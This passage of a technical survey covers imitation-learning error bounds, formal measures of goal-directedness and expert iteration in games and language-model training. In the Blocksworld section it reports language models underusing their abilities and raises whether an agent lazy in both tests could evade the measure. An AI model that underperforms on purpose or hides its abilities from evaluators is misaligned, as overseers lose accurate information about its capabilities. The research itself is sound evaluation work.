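A policy's choice in one state also affects which states it meets later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a proof that shows how per-state losses add up. Imagine that the policy plays the first t steps of an episode and an expert, such as a search, plays the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected return by the cost of a single decision. Adding up these changes over an episode of T steps gives

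V_expert − V_π = Σ_t E[Q_expert(s_t, expert's action) − Q_expert(s_t, policy's action)],

where Q_expert assumes that the expert takes over after the action. The expectation is over the states s_t that the policy itself reaches. If the three-action choice above comes up ten times in a row, and earlier choices don't affect later ones, policy A loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and policy B loses 1.0.

Imitation training, however, usually measures errors on the states that the expert visited. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1 and the policy departs from the expert with probability ε on the expert's states, the total extra loss over an episode of T steps can reach a bound of T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the policy's inability to get back on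 track after a mistake.

Suppose a driving policy leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and cannot return. On the road, it agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, but it spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 368 in a 1,000-step drive. If it could always return after one step, the averages would be about 0.1 and 1. The value gap differs between the two cases by a factor of about 50 over 100 steps and several hundred over 1,000, although the agreement gap on the road is the same.

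Two papers extend the result to tasks with no fixed end. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the value gap by 2·R_max/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies on the expert's states. R_max is the largest reward per step, and total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an average distance of 0.001 allows a value gap of up to 20, when the highest possible return is 100. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the value gap grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so no general bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

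Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in the states it reaches. Its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Their training method, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached. A search can supply the expert's move in any chess position, so measuring a chess network's gap on the positions from its own games is also practical.

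More recent work suggests that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators that maximize the log-probability of the expert's actions. For an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, they bound the loss by a multiple of

R·log|Π|/n,

where R is the largest total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and n is the number of expert episodes. The length of the episode doesn't appear. The proof looks at whole episodes: a policy that departs from the expert in only 1% of episodes can lose at most 1% of R on average, however long they are. A chess game is worth at most 1 point in total, so a longer game doesn't by itself raise this bound. But the result assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same weights at every step.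 A small network that imitates a deep search may well fail the requirement of exact representation.

When actions are continuous, as motor commands are, the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system it controls naturally recovers from small disturbances. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this with two systems that cannot be distinguished using the expert's data. An imitator that copies the expert well enough for one system destabilizes the other. In a simulation of such a case, policies that committed to several actions at a time did better than plain imitation, but sending no control signal eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

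This is again a worst case. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, and scaled the rewards to keep the total comparable across episode lengths. The imitators' loss relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the episode.

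## Formal measures of goal-directedness and how the gap compares

The gaps defined so far measure how far a policy falls short of a reference. Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness directly, but their formulas give different answers even for a simple case like a mouse looking for cheese. They differ mainly in how they score an agent that tries to reach a goal and fails.

### Predicting behavior from a goal

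The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from a utility function U and ask how an agent with that utility would behave at each level of skill. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies have the form

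π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s,a)),

where β controls how strongly the policy favors better actions. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit it becomes a perfect maximizer. (In tasks with several steps, Q includes a bonus for randomness in later choices.) MEG is the advantage of the best such prediction over a uniform guess among the |A| actions:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ_t (log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/|A|))].

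In their example, a mouse smells whether the cheese is to its left or right and then moves one way. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so its MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and the utility function then predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

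For a known objective in a fixed environment, MEG ranks policies that do better than chance in the same order as the gap index. This follows from a formula in the paper, in which the accuracy of the prediction changes as β rises at a rate equal to the expected utility of π minus that of π_β. The policy affects this rate only through its expected utility, so two policies with equal returns have equal MEG. In the earlier example with three actions, policy A, which never took the worthless action, has a MEG of 0.37 nats and policy B has 0.23, the same order as on the gap index.

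MEG takes some account of a task's difficulty, which the amortization gap ignores. MacDermott and colleagues used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent must reach a goal without the wind blowing it off a cliff. They computed optimal policies for goals of one to four squares. Each policy has a value gap of zero, but MEG was 37.8 nats for one goal square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. MEG also grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare.

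### Losing while trying to win

A weak player scores low on both MEG and the gap index. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, objected to tying goal-directedness to success in this way. AlphaGo wins against most opponents but would consistently lose to its successor AlphaZero. Only the opponent has changed, so it would be strange to conclude that AlphaGo no longer aims to win.

Shimi proposed a measure called focus. It uses a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else. A system has higher focus the closer it is to the nearest policy that reinforcement learning could produce for that reward, including half-trained policies. For deterministic policies, the distance can be the number of states in which they choose different actions. A half-trained Go program is one of the policies reinforcement learning could produce, so it has maximal focus on winning however often it loses. Focus therefore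 measures agreement, but with the nearest of many policies of different strengths rather than with a single optimizer.

It is hard to decide which policies to include. Training can start from any policy, so if it can also stop immediately, every policy belongs to the set and has maximal focus. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update every state at least once. A commenter replied that a Go program that had visited every state would be extremely strong, so the measure would again depend on competence. The condition also penalizes ignorance. Someone who likes sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter, whereas a policy trained on every state would already avoid it. Shimi dropped the condition but had no replacement.

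Another commenter gave an example where focus cannot distinguish two goals. In each of a row of 1,000 states, an agent can step forward or return to the start. One agent learns to reach state 500 and another to reach state 501. They act differently only in state 500, so each is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal.

One reply to the AlphaGo argument concerns very weak players. Shimi accepts that if someone plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win. A commenter added that if a system can't learn the rules, knowing that it wants to win predicts little except that it will keep playing. On Dennett's view, that leaves little reason to attribute the goal to it. In CliffWorld, for example, a policy that acted at random 70% of the time had a MEG of only 0.003 nats. This reply supports requiring a minimum level of competence before attributing a goal, but it doesn't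 support ranking players by strength above that level, and AlphaGo is far above it.

In a later post, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Shimi replaced the single score with four numbers for each goal:

- the complexity of the goal;
- how often the system reaches it across different environments, with a correction for goals that random behavior would reach anyway;
- efficiency, which is the number of steps an optimal policy needs divided by the number the system takes;
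- how well a policy trained on the goal explains the system's actions.

Efficiency is close to a value gap, so on this account the gap would be one component of goal-directedness among several.

The researcher John Wentworth objected that the formulas were arbitrary. For example, Shimi measured how badly a goal explains an action by dividing the value lost by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8, the error is 0.2. Adding 90 to both values leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the error to 0.02. Shimi came to agree with the criticism. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the gap index, but its use of random behavior as the zero point is also arbitrary, since the idea of pursuing a goal doesn't require it.

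### Measuring an agent against its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (V_π − V_random)/(V_able − V_random),

where V_able is the highest expected return that an agent with these capabilities could achieve. This is the gap index with a different reference point: the agent's own abilities take the place of an outside optimizer. A GD of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor.

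This change matters a lot in the mouse example. In the table, the gap index uses an optimizer that always knows where the cheese is, while MEG treats the cheese's position as the mouse's input.

| Mouse | Gap index | MEG (nats) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Perfect nose, goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Nose is right 80% of the time, always follows it | 0.6 | 0.19 | 1 |
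| Perfect nose, moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect nose, always runs away | −1 | 0.69 | −1 |

The second and third mice reach the cheese equally often, but only the third is doing its best. GD can distinguish them if someone has tested their sense of smell. The gap index and MEG could also account for a poor sense of smell. An optimizer with the same sense of smell would do no better than the third mouse, so that mouse's gap index would rise to 1, and its MEG would rise to 0.69 if the model used the smell as the input. Weak reasoning is harder to account for because nobody has a reference optimizer with the same reasoning limits.

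Everitt and colleagues therefore estimated ability from subtasks. They tested language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using the noisy readings.
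- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build those towers, with a 20% chance that any action turns into a random one and a 20% chance that a status report includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this starting from noisy readings.

The researchers also tested each skill by itself, such as estimating one block's height or building a specified pair of towers. They then simulated each main task 10,000 times, with errors drawn from these tests, to estimate what a model would earn if it performed every step as well as it did in isolation. For the two-block tower, the simulation added a model's typical measurement errors to the true heights and chose the two blocks that looked tallest.

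Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took the tests in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall somewhat short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring height was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

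To check whether a longer conversation made the models worse at measuring, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so the length of the conversation did not explain most of the loss.

Goal-directedness (GD) and performance sometimes diverged. No model solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high GD scores because they built about as well as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was the only task but did no better than the other models on the full version, so their GD was lower. The order of the models was roughly the same across the four tasks and largely matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved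 its results, but they remained far below its estimated ability.

These scores assume that a model tries hard in the short tests. Suppose the task is to pick the taller of two blocks, 8 and 9 centimeters high. An agent that measures each block once will choose correctly about 80% of the time. If it takes ten readings per block in a short test that asks only for heights, its estimated ability is near-perfect and its GD is 0.60. If it takes only one reading per block in that test too, its GD is 1, although it may be lazy in both settings. Everitt and colleagues argue that shorter tasks need less goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the scores would still miss an agent that is lazy in both. The scores also measure only commitment to the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may be pursuing that goal when it stops measuring.

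It is unclear how to apply GD to a chess network that performs one fixed computation per move. If its abilities are whatever that computation achieves, then V_able equals V_π and GD is always 1. The distinction between V_able and V_π would matter for a network that represents better moves than it plays. A network trained to imitate weak human players might do this, and retraining could reveal the better moves.

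### Every policy is optimal for something

All these comparisons are relative to a chosen objective, and some objectives make them trivial. For any deterministic policy, there is a reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. The policy has no value gap on that objective, even if it is a chess program that loses its queen for nothing in every game. A small gap is therefore informative only if the objective wasn't made to fit the behavior.

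MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by limiting which variables the utility function can depend on. It might depend on the agent's position, for example, but not on its actions. If it could depend on actions, every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. For this reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. But an agent can look aimless if the variable it pursues is left out. Shimi gives less weight to goals that are easy to satisfy. Otherwise, a system that only ever fetches bananas would be at least as focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess" as on fetching bananas.

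Even if an objective is sensible, another may describe the policy better. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, the optimal policy had a MEG of 18.9 nats for the actual reward. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the same policy, MEG rose to 35.4 nats. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behavior better. This is a problem for taking a small amortization gap as evidence that a policy pursues its training reward, because a policy can be optimal for that reward and still be better described by a narrower goal.

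Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't choose a single objective. They ask whether a policy looks like the product of maximizing any reward at all, and measure this with a ratio of likelihoods:

G(π) = P(π | random reward, then a near-optimal policy for it) / P(π | random policy).

Suppose a world has two states, and an agent in either one can stay or move to the other. There are four deterministic policies, so choosing one at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If each state instead gets a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better state and stay there. There is one such policy for each state, and each has a probability of 1/2, so G = 2 for both. The other two policies, staying in the starting state and moving back and forth forever, are never optimal, so G = 0. A variant of the measure samples sparse rewards, which are close to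 zero almost everywhere, so policies for them should need to look further ahead.

In larger worlds, nobody can calculate these probabilities directly. Xu and Rivera generate policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from a reward, then G = p/(1 − p). They tried this on 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which reward-maximizing policies did less often. The same features were not enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

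In one test, Xu and Rivera compared a search with a learned policy in a simulated taxi game. They trained tables of action values and took the best action in the table for each state. They also ran Monte Carlo tree search for 1,000 iterations, using those policies for its playouts, and expected the classifiers to rate the search as more goal-directed. The ratings were about the same, though less confident for the search. The ratings also barely changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxis got stuck in loops. They call these tests inconclusive. Since the classifiers barely responded to the loops, the similar ratings are only weak evidence that searching rather than looking up answers has little effect on goal-directedness as this measure defines it.

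They also fine-tuned three versions of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, with a training signal from one word fragment per answer, ten, or all of them. On a second set of problems, a classifier trained on the models' internal activity correctly ranked the versions by how sparse their training signal had been. Treating this ranking as a measure of goal-directedness requires the further assumption that a sparser signal makes a language model more goal-directed.

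*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score only indicates how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. This is true of the gap index, which depends on the choice of objective, reference optimizer, baseline and test cases. Two people who make the same choices will get the same number, but they could still disagree about whether it measures goal-directedness.

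### Behavior and beliefs in a grid world

An agent may also fall short because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such errors by combining behavioral tests with probes, which are small networks trained to read information from a model's internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved one step at a time through grids drawn in text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. They used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They compared its behavior with an optimal policy computed by A*, a standard shortest-path search algorithm.

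The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so in open rooms, but 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Its agreement gap therefore varied with the difficulty of the task rather than with incidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still chose optimal moves 97.2% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agreement gap of 2.8% does not show this pattern.

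In another test, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. With the key present, the model chose optimal moves slightly more often (76.0% against 74.3%) but reached the goal less often (71.4% against 75.5%). The differences are small for a sample of about 100 pairs of runs, but they show that the share of optimal moves and the success rate can move in opposite directions in a real agent as well as in a constructed example.

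To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The better type of probe was right for about 70% of squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. The researchers then computed the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes.

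This suggests that part of the gap comes from mistaken beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The percentages probably overstate that part, because there are only four possible moves and an inaccurate map will justify some mistakes by chance. Overall, the decoded map matched the model's moves less well than the real grid did (82.5% against 86.9%). The researchers attribute this to picking a single square each for the agent and the goal when the model's representation of both was blurred. Allowing several candidate squares raised the match above that of the real grid, but with more candidates, more moves automatically count as correct.

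The researchers used another set of probes to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% by chance. Longer sequences of moves were easier to predict before reasoning, when a probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The model's activity contains some information about later moves, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. When the researchers replaced activity in single layers at the positions where the probes had worked, the model's choice of move did not change. Its choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move.

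## Expert iteration: how the gap opens and closes during training

The scores compared so far apply to a finished policy. Many game networks, though, learned from a search that was itself getting stronger, so their gap kept changing as they trained. The usual name for this kind of training is expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it for the board game Hex, and DeepMind independently arrived at a version for AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero. The method pairs an expert, a slow search that finds good moves, with an apprentice, a fast network that learns to predict them. One round goes as follows:

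1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
2. The expert searches each saved position and records the move it prefers, or how it divided its visits among the moves.
3. A new apprentice trains on these records.
4. The program rebuilds the expert around the new apprentice, whose move probabilities now steer the search. The next round begins with this stronger expert.

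Without step 4, the method is essentially DAgger, the imitation method of Ross and colleagues, in which the apprentice learns to match a fixed teacher.

According to Anthony and colleagues, two things control the speed of learning. One is how far the expert exceeds the current apprentice, which sets a rough ceiling on the next apprentice. The other is how closely the next apprentice approaches that ceiling. In terms of playing strength,

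gain per round = (expert − old apprentice) − (expert − new apprentice).

If the search plays 300 Elo points above the network it is built on, and the next network ends up 100 points below the search, the new network is 200 points stronger than the old one. A large gap in the middle of training is therefore a good sign, because it leaves room for the next round to improve the network. The 300-point gap would be odd evidence that the network barely pursues winning.

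### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite edges. There are no draws. Anthony and colleagues used a 9-by-9 board. Their starting expert was a plain Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts and 10,000 simulations per move. It labelled 100,000 positions, each from a different game.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* compared two kinds of label. One network learned only the move the search chose, with the loss −log π(a*|s). The other learned each move's share of the visits, with the loss −Σ_a (n(s,a)/n(s))·log π(a|s). Visit shares partly reflect how bad a mistake is. Suppose a network gives the search's choice a probability of 0.3 and the runner-up 0.7. The chosen-move loss is 1.20 nats however close the decision was. The visit-share loss is 0.10 nats above its minimum if the visits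 split 51 to 49, and 1.14 nats above if they split 99 to 1.

The network trained on the search's chosen moves mispredicted the search's move 47.0% of the time, and the one trained on visit shares did so 47.7% of the time. Yet the second network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 57% against the first. The stronger network's agreement gap was therefore about the same as the weaker one's, or slightly larger.

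The researchers then added three more batches of 100,000 positions, this time from the apprentice's own games, and the network trained on visit shares improved by another 120 points. Without searching, it now won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had copied. With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 61%, so it is fair to call the network as strong as the search, but the results don't establish that it was stronger. The value gap had closed, although the earlier networks had picked a different move from the search nearly half the time (the final network may have agreed with it more often). One likely explanation is that many Hex positions offer several moves of similar value, and a search with random playouts chooses among them partly by luck. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of these choices can average out some of that luck.

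This result fits the goal reading, because the network was trained only on labels, never on a reward for winning, and still came to win as often as the search while choosing many different moves. But we would expect the same result from a good statistical summary of the search's preferences, so we can't use it to tell which reading is right.

The next step rebuilt the expert by using the network's move probabilities to guide the search, much as Leela Chess Zero does. The guided search beat the plain search in 97% of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. Running the network halved the search's speed, but this matters little because doubling the plain search's simulations won only 56% of games against the original. The network's weights had not changed, but its gap grew from roughly zero against the old expert to what must have been several hundred points against the new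 one.

Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training. The gap measured against a fixed search can therefore become negative, while the gap measured against the current search stays positive.

*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured that second gap at three points of one training run on the same board, comparing the network alone with the same network guiding a tree search of 800 simulations. The search was ahead by 481 Elo points at epoch 10, 244 at epoch 230 and 171 at epoch 450, when training ended. Each figure has its own rating scale, and the matches began from every legal first move, many of which nearly decide the game. Starting from such moves compresses the rating differences, probably more so between strong players, but the gap still clearly shrank. A network from an AlphaZero-style run ended with a gap of 123 points on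 the 9-by-9 board, and one trained the same way on the harder 13-by-13 board ended with a gap of 269.

DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, had a similar gap throughout its training on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) interprets this gap as the improvement that training exploits. Longer searches helped MuZero far more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man.

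### Atari apprentices that stayed behind

An earlier attempt to copy a search had gone less well. *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) trained networks to copy a tree search that played seven Atari games. For most games, the search simulated 10,000 trajectories of up to 300 steps for every decision. One network learned from 800 games that the search had played. Another used DAgger, learning from 200 of the search's games and 600 of its own, which the search labelled. The table gives average scores for the search and both networks, all of which took a random action 5% of the time.

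| Game | Network trained on the search's games | Network trained partly on its own games | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

Training the second network on states from its own play helped in four games and made little difference in the other three. The network still scored only 28% of the search's total in Space Invaders and 53% in Breakout.

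The comparison was uneven because the search read the complete internal state of the game, while the networks saw only the last four frames of the screen. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing information, as with the encoders that saw only part of the data. The networks also recovered badly from random actions. With these switched off, the second network's score rose from 215 to 380 in Breakout and from 13,189 to 20,025 in Q*bert. The new Q*bert score is higher than the search's, but the two are not comparable because the search still had random actions. The increases do suggest that a good part of the gap in these games came from how the networks played after a random action.

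These explanations have little to do with how strongly the networks were directed toward a high score. The Hex apprentice received the whole board as input, learned from visit shares and trained more on its own positions, and its gap closed.

### What a round of search does to a policy

Expert iteration works much like policy iteration, an older reinforcement learning procedure that estimates the value of each action under the current policy, shifts the policy towards the better actions, and repeats. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, in which search improves the policy and the network generalizes the improvement to other states.

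For AlphaZero's search, the objective in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* makes the improving step explicit. Its exact solution gives move a the probability

y(a) = λ·π_θ(a)/(α − q(a)),

where π_θ(a) is the network's probability, q(a) is the search's value estimate, λ is the weight that holds the search close to the network, and α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Moves with high estimates gain probability, and the others lose it.

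Suppose the search estimates the values of two moves as 0.5 and 0.6, and λ is 0.1. The network gives the second move a probability of 0.2, which the formula raises to 0.447. If the next network learns this target perfectly and the estimates stay the same, the following rounds raise the probability to 0.669, 0.818, 0.904 and 0.951. With these numbers, each round takes the square root of the previous probability. The gap between search and network, measured by the search's estimates, shrinks from 0.025 in the first round to 0.005 in the fifth. A round would leave the network unchanged only if the search gave every move the same value, and the process settles when nearly all the probability is on the moves that the search rates highest.

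The probabilities and the measured gap change in exactly the same way even if the estimates are wrong. If the true values are reversed, with 0.6 for the first move and 0.5 for the second, the true expected return falls from 0.58 to about 0.505 during training.

### Why the gap may vanish

As with the objective J, a policy with no gap in any state is optimal if the value estimates are exact. This is the best theoretical support that expert iteration gives the goal reading.

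A search can also be too weak to find the improvements that exist. Ms. Pac-Man offers up to 18 actions, so a search with 5 simulations leaves most of them untried. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* reports that a scaled-down MuZero learned much less with 5 simulations per move than with 50. This was partly because the network was trained on visit counts, which are whole numbers and record the search's results only crudely after five simulations. The network did much better with the same five simulations when it was trained on y computed from the value estimates instead. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero doesn't guarantee any improvement when simulations are few. A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, restores the guarantee by sampling a few candidate moves and eliminating the weaker ones in stages. So one program can find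 an improvement that another misses, even if both have the same network and number of simulations.

Finally, the search and the network may make the same mistakes. Guo and colleagues found a clear case in Seaquest, where a submarine earns a large reward for collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the 300 steps that the search looked ahead, so neither the search nor the networks that copied it favored moves that would save divers. Comparing the two would show no gap on this point. Running more simulations to the same depth, the obvious remedy for a weak search, wouldn't have revealed one either.

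In two-player games, the search may overlook the same opponent replies as the network. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) point out in *BRExIt* that standard expert iteration uses the apprentice's probabilities for both sides' moves in the tree. If the apprentice gives a strong reply a low probability, the search will at first rarely examine that reply for the opponent, and a losing move can look safe. With unlimited simulations the search would still find the refutation, but training runs use a few hundred.

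A network's errors can also reinforce themselves through its training data. An early design described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* saved computation by searching the last part of very long games only briefly and leaving it out of the training data. The network then became bad at finishing won games, so more games reached the move limit. Those games got their outcome labels from a shallow search that used the same network. In the worst period, 27–32% of games reached the limit and 36–38% of training positions had such labels. The problem went away after the program restored the missing endgames and ran a full search at the cutoff, though other settings changed at the same time. Nobody tracked the search gap during this episode, so it shows how the errors arise but not that they closed the gap.

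Training can also stall while the gap is still large. Late in the same project, more than nine hours of further training changed the program's average rating with 64 searches per move by only 3 points. The final network still rated about 800 points higher with 100 searches than with none, so search was improving its play, but the network had stopped learning from that improvement. Suggested remedies include a larger network and more search during self-play.

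### Sampling and checking in language models

The loop also works outside board games. A language model can write many answers to a mathematics problem, a checker can pick out the correct ones, and the model can train on those. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls this expert iteration, with sampling and selection as the improvement step and supervised training as the distillation step.

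The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the search gap on that problem is pass@k − p. With eight samples and p = 0.2, pass@8 is 0.83 and the gap is 0.63. At p = 0.001 the gap is only 0.007, and at p = 0.999 it is 0.001. A problem that the model almost never solves looks nearly the same on this measure as one that it almost always solves.

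*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) uses the gap to choose which problems to train on. A model answers each problem once, then eight more times, and trains only on problems where the first answer was wrong but one of the eight was right. On LogiQA 2.0, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, accuracy with one answer per question rose from 50.3% to 62.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 47.3% to 51.9% for Mistral-7B, and only from 68.5% to 68.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

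The amount that sampling could recover explains much of the difference. Drawing eight samples turned wrong answers into right ones on about a quarter of all test questions for Llama, under a tenth for Mistral and about 2% for Qwen. Qwen therefore had almost no gap, but it still got nearly a third of the LogiQA questions wrong. Its search could not produce better answers because it only drew more samples from Qwen itself.

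On a multiple-choice test, a success among the samples may be luck, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within eight tries 90% of the time. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the trained models' answers among similar questions, far fewer recovered failures came out correct, which suggests that the models had learned more than which letters to favour.

They also split the change in accuracy into three parts:

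change = failures corrected that sampling had solved + failures corrected that sampling had missed − earlier successes lost.

In the Llama experiments, replacing the recovered failures with an equal number of failures chosen from the answer key lowered scores by 9.5 points on LogiQA and 6.9 on a second test, mostly because the model lost questions it used to get right. Sampling had missed about half of the replacements. Failures first solved on the fifth to eighth sample also added no measurable benefit, because each took the place of an old success that the model could have trained on again. In this setting at least, a gap is most useful for training when a few samples can close it.

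### One attempt against many

Much current work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers each problem several times and training raises the probability of the answers that pass a check. GRPO is a widely used training algorithm. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes another, GGPO, and reports results for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on five benchmarks.

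| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@32 − pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.2% | 47.4% | 62.7% | 43.4 points |
| After GRPO | 42.6% | 61.4% | 69.4% | 26.8 points |
| After GGPO | 46.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 27.3 points |

After training, the model could find in one attempt much of what it had previously needed up to 32 attempts to find. GGPO did better than GRPO in every column but left a slightly larger gap, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model.

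The gap can also shrink because pass@k falls. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models overtake their trained versions when given enough samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) connects this finding with work on falling diversity in the answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 256 samples will contain a correct answer 92% of the time, but a training group of eight will contain one only 8% of the time. Training therefore seldom has a correct answer to reinforce.

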